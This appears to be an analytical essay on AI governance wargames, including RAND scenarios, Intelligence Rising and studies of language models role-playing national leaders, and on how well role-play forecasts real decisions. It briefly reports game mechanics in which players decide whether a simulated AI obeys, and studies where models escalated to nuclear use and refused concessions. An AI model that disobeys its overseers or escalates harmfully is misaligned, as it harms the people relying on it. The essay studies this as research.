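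In Cyber Surprise, China has a new AI system that repairs weaknesses in software, and American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and the evidence points to China but isn't conclusive. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of the six sessions, many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the system or using the remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested acquiring the model through an intelligence operation.

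This willingness to escalate contrasts with the players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons in the Cold War crisis games. There are many possible reasons, including that sabotage is a much smaller step than a nuclear strike. Another is that the Cold War players faced opponents who could respond. Players who recommend sabotage in Cyber Surprise know that retaliation is possible, but no opposing team is planning it, which may make aggressive options seem less risky than they would in a game with a Chinese team.

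The later summaries are broader. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games about economic crisis and civil society. Players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight, capture political processes and come to rival the power of governments. They also found no easy answer to competition with China, since adopting AI quickly could cause unrest at home and adopting it slowly could mean falling behind internationally. The paper's recommendations include government teams that can evaluate advanced AI without relying on the companies' own reports, and plans for dealing with dominant companies through measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention.

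In the Intelligence Rising games, companies resisted their governments, and some kept control over whether to deploy the technology. Participants in RAND's economic games said they feared something similar. If many former officials share this fear, that matters for policy, but it is weaker evidence that companies would behave this way, because no player in RAND's games had a company's interests to defend against the other players.

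### Three European cabinets

The same method gave somewhat different results in Europe, where the government in the story had a stake in the company that caused the trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet.

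In the first turn, criminals launch large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has funded and publicly backed. If the government acted against the developer, it would have to admit a failure and accept the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset. Officials also have no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depend on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased assessments.

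This government would be near the state end of a scale from private to state control, because it has money in the company and has publicly committed to its success. Yet those ties made it harder for the government to act. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding could also give governments leverage to demand more information from developers. Whether funding weakens or strengthens a government's position may depend on whether it sets its conditions before it pays.

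The second turn introduces a competing model with the same capabilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The government now has no developer to pressure. The designers wrote this loss of control into the scenario, so it isn't a finding, but the officials decided how to respond. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with a few trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries, and they found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. They wanted multilateral arrangements that could start quickly, and agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without thresholds, the groups spent time debating what they were facing.

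The stages in NATO's Cold War crisis procedure were thresholds of this kind, and they mostly became another thing for the players to argue about. A threshold might help the European officials decide faster, or they might have the same argument in different terms. Another round of exercises with a draft threshold would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### The designs side by side

| Exercise | Who the players are | What the designers fix | Who adjudicates | Governance the players can change | Runs |
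|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Governments, AI companies, the safety community, the AI systems | Starting world, pace of AI progress, and in some variants one government's attitude | A facilitator from the project; dice set the AI's values | Regulation, treaties, control inside companies, whether the AI obeys | Roughly 25 behind *AI 2027*, and others since |
| Animal-advocacy version | The above without a safety community, plus food companies, advocates, funders and media | A 2029 scenario and the arrival of AGI after round two | The organisers | As above, plus trade rules, food policy and the legal status of charities | One in Warsaw, after two trials |
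| Tsunami | National leaders | AGI as the subject | – | Relations between states | – |
| Day After, United States | Advisers to one president | The crisis, both turns, every rival and every company | Nobody; the second turn is already written | Only what the advisers recommend | 4 of Robot Insurgency, 6 of Two Moonshots, 6 of Cyber Surprise |
| Day After, Europe | One national Cabinet | The same, plus the state's backing for the developer | Nobody | Only what the Cabinet would do | 3 with senior officials |

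There have been more Day After games than the last column suggests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports another ten, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus. When the first reports came out in late 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now refers to hundreds of games.

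Adding up the published game counts would be a mistake, because some games probably appear in more than one report. Besides the 26 economic games, RAND has summarized 26 games with five scenarios and 17 games held or set in Europe. The two sets of 26 both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap. The runs of one scenario aren't exact repeats either. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency as they went along, to sharpen the discussion.

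### Why one side's advice isn't an equilibrium

A Day After game shows how people on one side respond to the one choice in the script. Even after hundreds of these games, we would not know where a contest between two governments would end up. In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own. To find one, we need to know how each side would respond to every choice the other might make.

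Suppose the United States and China can each either race to AGI or hold back. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the United States. China's are the mirror image.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 or 5 | 1 |

If racing against a restrained China is worth 3 to the United States, there are two equilibria, one where both countries race and one where both hold back. When both hold back, neither has a reason to cheat, so a treaty would largely enforce itself. If racing against a restrained China is worth 5, each country wants to race whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is then a race, and a treaty would need inspections and penalties.

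In Two Moonshots, China is already racing, which puts the American players in the right-hand column. There, a team that accepted these numbers would race in either world, because 1 is better than 0. Running the game 600 times instead of six wouldn't tell us which world we are in, because the players never face a China that holds back. We would also need China's numbers, which no American committee can supply.

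The players reveal how people with some experience of government weigh these outcomes, and which beliefs make them change their minds. The players in Two Moonshots who wanted an understanding with China evidently put a low value on winning a dangerous race. China wasn't there, so their choices don't show whether it would accept. RAND doesn't present the series as an answer to that question, and Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

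RAND has studied equilibrium separately, using mathematical models. One model of the race suggests that incentives will favour faster development until competitors can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another model to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. These models include the rival that the Day After games leave out, but the modeller has to assume what the rival wants.

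A designer could instead have one group advise the American president and another the Chinese leadership, with each group's first-turn recommendations becoming the other's crisis in the second turn. Someone would have to adjudicate, and the second turn would be different in every run. RAND would lose the main advantage of its script, which is that every group faces nearly the same problem, so their answers can be compared. Smith and colleagues plan a more modest change, in which some future players of Robot Insurgency may be able to trace the attack quickly. If those groups turn to China sooner than the earlier ones did, that will be decent evidence of how better forensics would change American advice, but not of how Beijing would reply.

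## Can people or language models stand in for the leaders of states and labs?

Adding a Chinese team to RAND's games would supply the missing responses from Beijing, but players would have to invent them. In Intelligence Rising, the people playing China were usually Europeans or Americans with some interest in AI risk.

### Who played Intelligence Rising?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that their players tended to be younger, more educated and more affluent people from Europe and North America. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the United States, six in Belgium, Sweden or France, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, mostly in circles already interested in AI strategy. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who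 work on risks from AI.

University courses, training courses and student groups accounted for 19 of the other 38 games. Think tanks and NGOs had seven, AI companies four, academic groups three and insurers two, with three listed as "other". The list has no category for governments. In the four games at AI companies, some staff presumably played an AI company, which may be the closest any of the 43 games came to having people play themselves.

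At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the moves more realistic. That seems right for a lab's research plans but less so for a government's decisions, because someone can know how to train a model without knowing how a Chinese leader keeps his colleagues in line or how a president gets a bill through the Senate.

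Players with technical training also often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to emphasise governance structures or markets. So how much a game deals with governance depends partly on who plays. The facilitators found that government teams often struggled to invent effective regulations, which they took as a reason for outside experts to advise governments early. But the teams may have struggled simply because they had only two or three students each, far fewer people than a ministry.

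### Why did "China" behave so well?

The facilitators found that China was typically more responsible and predictable than the United States in the games. Players on the Chinese team assigned researchers to AI safety, or had Tencent do so, and raised the subject with American companies. When China won the race, it had often reduced the risks from AI as far as possible. "Responsible" here refers only to care about safety. In the 2021 game, China's player spent years checking that his AI system was safe and then used it to impose communist rule on the world.

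The rules explain part of this, since they give China no elections and an easier route to controlling its companies. The choice of players may explain much of the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, but doubt that confidence made a portrayal accurate. A player who worries about AI risk and doesn't know what a Chinese leader would do will probably have the leader do what they would do themselves. The same player knows plenty about American politics, including its dysfunction, and can use that knowledge to make the US team behave badly.

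An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the real American and Chinese governments would each choose the safer option in 40% of decisions, while players following their own views would choose it in 90%. When playing the United States, players draw on knowledge of the real government for 80% of decisions, but when playing China they do so for only 30%. They follow their own views in the rest.

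| Team | Safer choices from knowledge | Safer choices from own views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% × 40% = 32% | 20% × 90% = 18% | 50% |
| China | 30% × 40% = 12% | 70% × 90% = 63% | 75% |

"China" looks far more responsible, although the two governments in the example are identical. Running ten times as many games with the same sort of players would measure the 25-point gap more precisely, but the gap still wouldn't reflect a real difference between the governments.

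The real Chinese government might well be the more cautious of the two, but the games are poor evidence of this. Even so, they seem to have influenced the three facilitators who ran them. The facilitators, who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, grew more accepting over the years of the idea that China might win an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Part of their reasoning, that losing a race while keeping your autonomy is better than a global catastrophe, holds however players portrayed China. But whether a Chinese victory would also be safe depends on how the real government would behave.

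### The same players, a different president

Players also found it hard to portray their own country, since even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. After an election, players who have spent an hour building a strategy as Democrats may have to decide what a Republican president thinks of the treaty they just negotiated. Some will withdraw from it because the role seems to demand it, and others will keep it because they are proud of it.

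Players portrayed a new Republican president in different ways, and the facilitators interpreted this variation as a sign of how uncertain the real outcome would be. This doesn't follow, because the portrayals would vary just as much if the real president were predictable but the players didn't know how to predict him.

This is discouraging for the harder roles. Americans hear about both of their parties constantly, so if they can't switch between playing them, Europeans are unlikely to do better at playing the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. A designer could at least bring in new players after an election, ideally people who vote for the winning party.

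### Do experts decide differently?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from surveys. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Kertzer of 162 paired experiments on elites and members of the public. Each experiment changes one detail of a scenario and measures how people's answers change. The changes in the two groups' answers did not differ in direction in over 98% of cases, or in size in almost 90%.

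Each experiment changes one detail of a scenario and measures how people's answers change. The two groups' responses did not differ in direction in over 98% of cases, and did not differ in size in almost 90%.

This is reassuring only about the effect of a change. If adding inspections raised support for a treaty from 50% to 70% among students and from 20% to 40% among ministers, the effect would be 20 points in both groups, but most students would sign and most ministers wouldn't. A game is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a treaty than for predicting what a president will decide. Other studies have also found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear issues, which is why *Out of the Loop Again* includes a separate experiment on 117 British MPs. A decision to deploy RTAI may be more like a nuclear decision than an ordinary policy question. Survey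 respondents also don't face an opponent, as leaders making that decision would.

Some wargames now use the same method of changing one detail at a time. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. It cites *Wargaming for International Relations* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) for the design, and *Next Generation Wargames* (Reddie and colleagues, 2018) for the wider use of large datasets to overcome small samples.

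Each team advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan. In the first move, the researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon and how well its crew had trained. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. The experts' choices changed with China's posture, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect.

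Differences between teams also persisted. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move had a 94% chance of acting aggressively again, compared with 65% for teams that had tried to de-escalate. A single session therefore shows a good deal about one team's temperament.

Lamparth and colleagues had no group of non-experts, so their experiment can't show whether expertise mattered. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) describes a design that could, in which 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience and 29 Master's students with none played the same cybersecurity game in separate groups. The players weren't allowed to talk, which wouldn't work in a game about treaties, but researchers could easily run the same Intelligence Rising scenario with several groups of students and several groups of former officials.

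### What do low stakes do?

Players in a role-play can't lose a real election or company. This might make them more reckless than the people they represent, or more selfless, since someone playing a chief executive can give up a lead without losing a fortune. Officials in the Cold War games stayed cautious even though nothing was at stake, while many of the advisers in Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage China's system. So it isn't obvious which way to correct the results.

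Players seem to want something to happen. In a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, wargamers listed a strong bias toward action among the problems of games with human players. It is dull to play a government that spends two years waiting for a committee to report, even though that may be realistic.

A small experiment offers some evidence on how people respond to danger in a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Domingos and Han tested on human players. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which advances them by 1, and unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5 and has a higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. But the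 winner risks losing everything, with a probability equal to a fixed maximum times the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development.

With a maximum risk of 90%, a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe works out as follows:

| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Chance of losing everything | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 |
| 1 | 10% | 99 |
| 5 | 50% | 58 |
| 9 | 90% | 12 |

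Players are therefore strongly tempted to cheat once, even though cheating throughout would serve them very badly. Retaliation by a rival affects whether cheating is worthwhile, so the players' expectations of each other matter a great deal.

Domingos and Han found no clear difference in behaviour between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, though this doesn't prove that the risk was irrelevant. In exploratory analyses, unsafe choices were associated with the opponent's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. If people in a race respond mainly to each other, a facilitator's warnings about catastrophe may discourage unsafe choices less than one visible act of restraint by a rival.

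### Cheap players

Language models are one way to address the shortage of players. The wargamers in War on the Rocks say these models make it possible to run hundreds of games in hours, whereas dozens of games with human players would take months.

In an early comparison with human experts, Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan scenario to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They ran 80 simulated games for each configuration, with one model writing a whole team's discussion and decisions. Of the game's 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The newer models were therefore no closer to the humans on this measure.

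The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions. They also suggested fine-tuning (further training) a model for each simulated player, but doubted that this would resolve the models' unpredictable strategic preferences.

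More recent models still diverge from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six of these models the same briefings and action menus that groups of MBA students had used in four political simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but agreement fell to 16% to 33% in the second.

Each menu had three to six options, so a model choosing at random would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The second-round figures are hardly better than that. Agreement fell partly because a wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round. It would also help to know how often a second group of students would have matched the first. If two groups agree only a third of the time, a model that does the same is about as good a substitute as another group of students.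 In both cases, the students are themselves substitutes for governments.

### The goal in the prompt

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

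Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These percentages appear to rest on 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so one appearance changes a percentage by about seven points. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times one of the game's random accidents had escalated a less extreme choice.

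For AI governance, it is more worrying that the models never made a concession. They had eight to choose from, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. A treaty on AI is an exchange of concessions, so models that behave this way would be poor stand-ins for the leaders negotiating one.

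GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme, often with a regime facing a first strike or annihilation, and that the findings can't be extrapolated to the real world.

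The wargamers writing in War on the Rocks had expected similar escalation when they ran language models through a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. In the first version, the models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, the wargamers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

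This suggests that the objective matters a lot, although the wargamers ran each version only a few times. They mention another explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think models escalate because their training texts contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be true. Unlike Payne, the wargamers also allowed free-form moves, and they don't know which difference was responsible.

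The same doubt applies to games with human players. In Intelligence Rising, players win by achieving a lasting lead or safe RTAI, so when they race, they are partly following instructions. Removing the victory conditions from half the sessions would show how much players race without them.

### A Russia that was too reasonable

An exercise at George Mason University in November 2025 produced almost the opposite of Payne's result. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and military representatives faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's prompt included a penalty for escalation and instructions to weigh the priorities of various Russian institutions.

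When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, protested to the UN and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this style of pressure, but the experts thought the model was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it showed none of the volatility or personal risk-taking they associated with Vladimir Putin. It also once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which had no apparent connection to any Russian goal.

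Wolfe attributes the restraint partly to the escalation penalty and partly to training on texts that favour reasoned consensus. She recommends adding a profile of the leader that covers his tolerance for risk and what provokes him. This would probably make the model more convincing, but if experts' beliefs about Putin go into the prompt and experts then judge the result, their approval mainly shows that the model followed the prompt.

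A similar profile for the head of an AI lab would be harder to check. Russia has a long record of behaviour in crises, but no chief executive has ever had to decide whether to deploy RTAI.

### Models as advisers

Using the model to advise human players avoids some of these problems. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which six people responded to a geopolitical crisis, each with help from GPT-4o. The CIA's digital innovation directorate designed the game with In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Players could choose an adviser with a particular temperament, such as a pacifist, an aggressor or a strategist.

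Three quarters of the participants said their adviser had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. (Three quarters of six isn't a whole number, so perhaps only four people answered.) This is a modest answer to Schelling's impossibility theorem, since a model can sometimes suggest options a person wouldn't have thought of. The person still decides whether the suggestion is good, and the model doesn't need to resemble a real leader.

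Brennan and colleagues found that different personas responded in distinctive ways, which seems to conflict with the Taiwan game, where pacifists and sociopaths behaved identically. But an adviser can sound aggressive without changing the team's decision. The underlying model also matters. In tests with Mistral 7B, a small model, responses often drifted towards diplomacy even when this contradicted the persona.

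Snow Globe can also adjudicate moves and generate new events, which would remove the human facilitator's bias. But if the same model plays China and decides whether China's secret training succeeds, its assumptions affect both China's choices and their outcomes.

### Do the models understand the race?

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models on a subject closer to AI governance, a race in which companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Each race had two to five companies. Before interpreting any choices, they checked whether a model could remember the rules, keep track of the race and calculate the payoffs. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two choices, could change what a model did later, even though the game was the same.

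Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play also responded differently to risk, to their opponents and to being ahead or behind, so a single figure such as "models race 60% of the time" would not show these differences.

The game has no governments, and the companies can't negotiate a rule. A designer who added governments and negotiation would need further checks, such as whether the model playing a regulator can still correctly state in the fourth round what the treaty prohibits. Otherwise the designer might mistake a violation caused by losing track of the terms for a strategic one.

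### What more runs can fix

Repeating a game reduces sampling error, the chance that one lucky roll or one unusual player produced the result, but it can't correct a wrong picture of the actor. The wargamers in War on the Rocks compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Solopova and colleagues found that agreement among their six models was higher than agreement between the models and the students, but only by a tiny margin. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, warns that a government whose advisory systems all used one company's models would rely on a single set of geopolitical assumptions. It also treats "Denmark" as shorthand for a model given the Denmark prompt. *Multi-Agent Strategic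 Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly doesn't claim that models behave like human decision-makers or states. The same caution would be useful with human players, since "China" in Intelligence Rising usually meant a few Westerners playing a Chinese role.

Repeated runs can still show how much the outcome depends on assumptions about an actor's motives. A designer could replay the same treaty with a Chinese government that fears losing control of AI, and again with one that fears only American dominance. If the treaty collapses in both versions, an error about the government's motives may not change the conclusion. If it collapses in only one, the next step is to ask people who know the Chinese government which version is closer, because more runs can't settle that.

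## How well have role-plays anticipated real decisions?

People who know the Chinese government can judge how accurately players portray it. Researchers can also test role-play by having players act out a past conflict, without telling them how it ended, and checking whether they reach the same decision as the real parties. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, ran the main experiments of this kind. Their role-players, most of them students, predicted the real decision about twice as often as game theory experts did. But each of those conflicts came down to a single decision, whereas a game like Intelligence Rising covers a decade of events.

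### Old disputes in disguise

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of forecasting six real conflicts. In one conflict, Dutch artists demanded financial support from their government. In another, American football players and team owners disputed how to share revenue. The rest concerned an appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets, an investment at British Steel, a nurses' strike over pay, and a drug company's policy on a product called Panalba. Armstrong and his colleagues had already used four of the six conflicts, and Green included their results.

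Green picked conflicts that people were unlikely to recognise. He disguised the steel company and replaced the real names in the nurses' dispute after one volunteer objected to playing a real person. When a game theorist recognised the artists' protest, Green excluded that forecast.

All participants received the same description of a conflict and the same list of three to six possible decisions. Some, mostly students, chose the decision they thought most likely, which Green calls unaided judgement. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, and the 21 who took part used their expertise to choose. The role-players each read their own role first and then the description. They met in character, negotiated for up to about an hour, and marked the option closest to their decision.

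On average, the role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Picking at random would have scored 27%.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts: an employee's grievance about her pay grade, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a 1975 dispute over Euphrates water in which Iraq and Syria massed troops. Green left out Panalba because its role-players were all on the same side. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

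| Conflict | Chance | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Supermarket sales | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
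| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people would have expected this result. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess each method's accuracy, the median guesses were 50% for game theorists and only 40% for role-play by novices.

The Euphrates result is mildly encouraging for games in which Westerners play China. Students played the governments of two Arab military dictatorships, and nine of the ten groups correctly predicted the decision. But this was one of the easier conflicts to predict, and half of the students who only read about it were right too.

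Careful casting made little difference in the steel case, the only one where Green compared it with random casting. In one session, he asked for "natural leaders" to play the chairman and gave the financial and planning roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of the eight groups cast this way matched the real decision, as did five of the nine cast at random.

Panalba is the closest of Green's conflicts to one of RAND's Day After games, because a single group deliberated with no opponent in the room. Role-players still did much better than unaided judges, at 76% to 34%, but in this case game theorists did better than both, at 84%. So one-sided role-play can be a decent guide to what that side will decide, but not to how an opponent would reply.

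### Does it help to imagine the other side?

Analysts often try to think as an adversary would, which is much easier than assembling a group of players. Green and Armstrong (2009) tested this approach in *Role thinking*. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think through how each party in a conflict would see it, and then to forecast the decision. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

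This fits Schelling's point that one person can't reproduce the misunderstandings between two separate sides. The result is also evidence against using written scenarios to forecast bargaining, even when the author has thought hard about every government's interests. It may be evidence against some uses of language models too. When one model writes a whole team's discussion, as in the simulated Taiwan crisis, the process looks more like role thinking than role-play, though Green and Armstrong didn't test any models.

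*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing. Working systematically from similar past conflicts showed some promise. People who did this were right 45% of the time, according to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. The method is less accurate than role-play, but it needs no players. For AI, the difficulty would be finding past conflicts that are similar enough.

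### The critics and the replies

In separate commentaries, Goodwin and a group led by Erev suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green's 2005 study was partly a reply to them. He inferred which types game theorists considered suitable from their published predictions about real conflicts, and chose three new cases to match. The game theorists improved to 39% on the new conflicts, but role-players scored 63%.

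It's also unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. Green asked five economics students to rate how much of it appeared in the experts' explanations of their forecasts, and most of the ratings were low. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, against 33% for the others, though this difference could easily be chance. Six of the experts who declined to take part said it wasn't appropriate to apply game theory to these problems. The experiments are therefore a better test of asking a game theorist for a quick opinion than of building a proper model.

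Reviewers of the first paper also complained about small samples and inconsistent procedures. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied that surveys of expert opinion need only five to 20 experts, and that varying the procedure helps show whether it matters. Neither reply addresses the number of conflicts, which seems the more important limit because having more students role-play the nurses' strike would teach us very little about other disputes.

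By that standard the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, the chance of role-players coming out ahead in all eight conflicts would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. This assumes the eight are a fair sample of conflicts, but the researchers chose them.

The researchers were not neutral about the result. Armstrong had recommended role-play for years, and much of the data was his own. He discloses that he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he promised in advance, with an editor's permission, that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) maintained that none of the commentators' points undermined his conclusion.

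A biased researcher could have influenced the outcome through the descriptions, since the people who wrote them could know how each conflict had ended. But the unaided judges read the same descriptions and did barely better than chance, so the text can't have revealed the answer. It might still have influenced people who argued about it for an hour. Armstrong wanted somebody who believed in game theory to repeat the experiments, which would be the best way to find out whether it had.

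### Why a decade is harder than a dispute

Avin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that role-play produces better forecasts than unaided judgement "in certain situations". Their claim is accurate, but Intelligence Rising differs from those situations in several ways.

Green's role-players had to choose their decision from a list. Green knew what had really happened, so he could make sure the list included it. Role-players who came up with something unusual had to choose the nearest item. Nobody can write such a list for AI governance in 2035 and be confident that it includes what will actually happen. Intelligence Rising avoids this problem by letting players propose nearly anything, but that makes it very hard to judge whether a session predicted events correctly.

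Errors also accumulate. Suppose a decade of governance depended on five successive decisions, and role-players got each one right 62% of the time if they had got the earlier ones right. They would reproduce the whole sequence in only about 9% of sessions (0.62⁵). That is about 50 times as often as guessing with a 28% chance each time, which would succeed in 0.2%. Five decisions is also a low estimate, because the four teams in Intelligence Rising together take eight policy actions every turn.

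Green's players also started with an accurate account of a real dispute and its parties, whereas by the third turn of Intelligence Rising, players are responding to technologies the designers imagined and events that a facilitator or a die roll has determined. Even if players behave exactly as real leaders would, the session will be a poor forecast if the situation never arises.

Finally, Green could combine many runs of the same conflict, and doing so gave the right answer in seven of the eight. The artists' protest shows the limits of this. Only 29% of the role-plays matched the real decision, which was that the government gave in, so adding more runs would have made the wrong answer look more certain. (Nearly all of the other runs ended in something similar, so a planner who had watched them would not have been completely surprised.)

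Less common results can be useful too. Armstrong describes a case in which the International Institute of Forecasters was negotiating royalties for its journal with the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judges put the chance that the talks would end the contract at 12%, but this happened in 42% of role-plays. The contract was cancelled, so a forecaster who reported only the most common result would have wrongly predicted a deal. Negotiators working on an AI training treaty would likewise want to know if the treaty collapsed in four out of ten runs.

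These experiments support using role-play for one negotiation at a time. A group that wants to know how a company might respond to a particular draft licence faces nearly the same problem as Green did with the nurses, unlike a group that wants to know who will control AI in ten years.

### What the SIGMA games foresaw in Vietnam

A good forecast is of little use if the people who asked for it don't believe it. The best-known example is SIGMA, a series of war games about Vietnam run in the 1960s by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces. H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) describes two of the games, both from 1964.

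The second, in September 1964, explored a plan to bomb North Vietnam with gradually increasing force until its government stopped supporting the insurgency in the South. Senior officials took part, including McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. In the game, the bombing didn't break North Vietnam's will, and the United States faced a much larger ground war.

The war itself went much as the game had. Despite the game, Bundy recommended a campaign of sustained bombing in February 1965. The bombing began in March, the same month the first American combat units landed, and by the end of 1968 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam.

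The game supported more than one lesson, so the officials did not necessarily ignore its result. A game can show a policy failing without showing which alternative would have worked. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, wanted much heavier bombing from the start, and someone with his views could take the result as proof that gradual bombing was the mistake.

An intelligence panel also reached this conclusion without a game. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's history of the Vietnam War, record that in November 1964 the panel doubted that bombing would break North Vietnam's will. SIGMA is also famous because it was right. To judge such games as forecasts, we would need to know how many others from those years predicted wars or collapses that never came.

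SIGMA was closer in design to Green's experiments than to Intelligence Rising. It dealt with existing countries, a specific plan and the near future, and its players knew a good deal about the subject.

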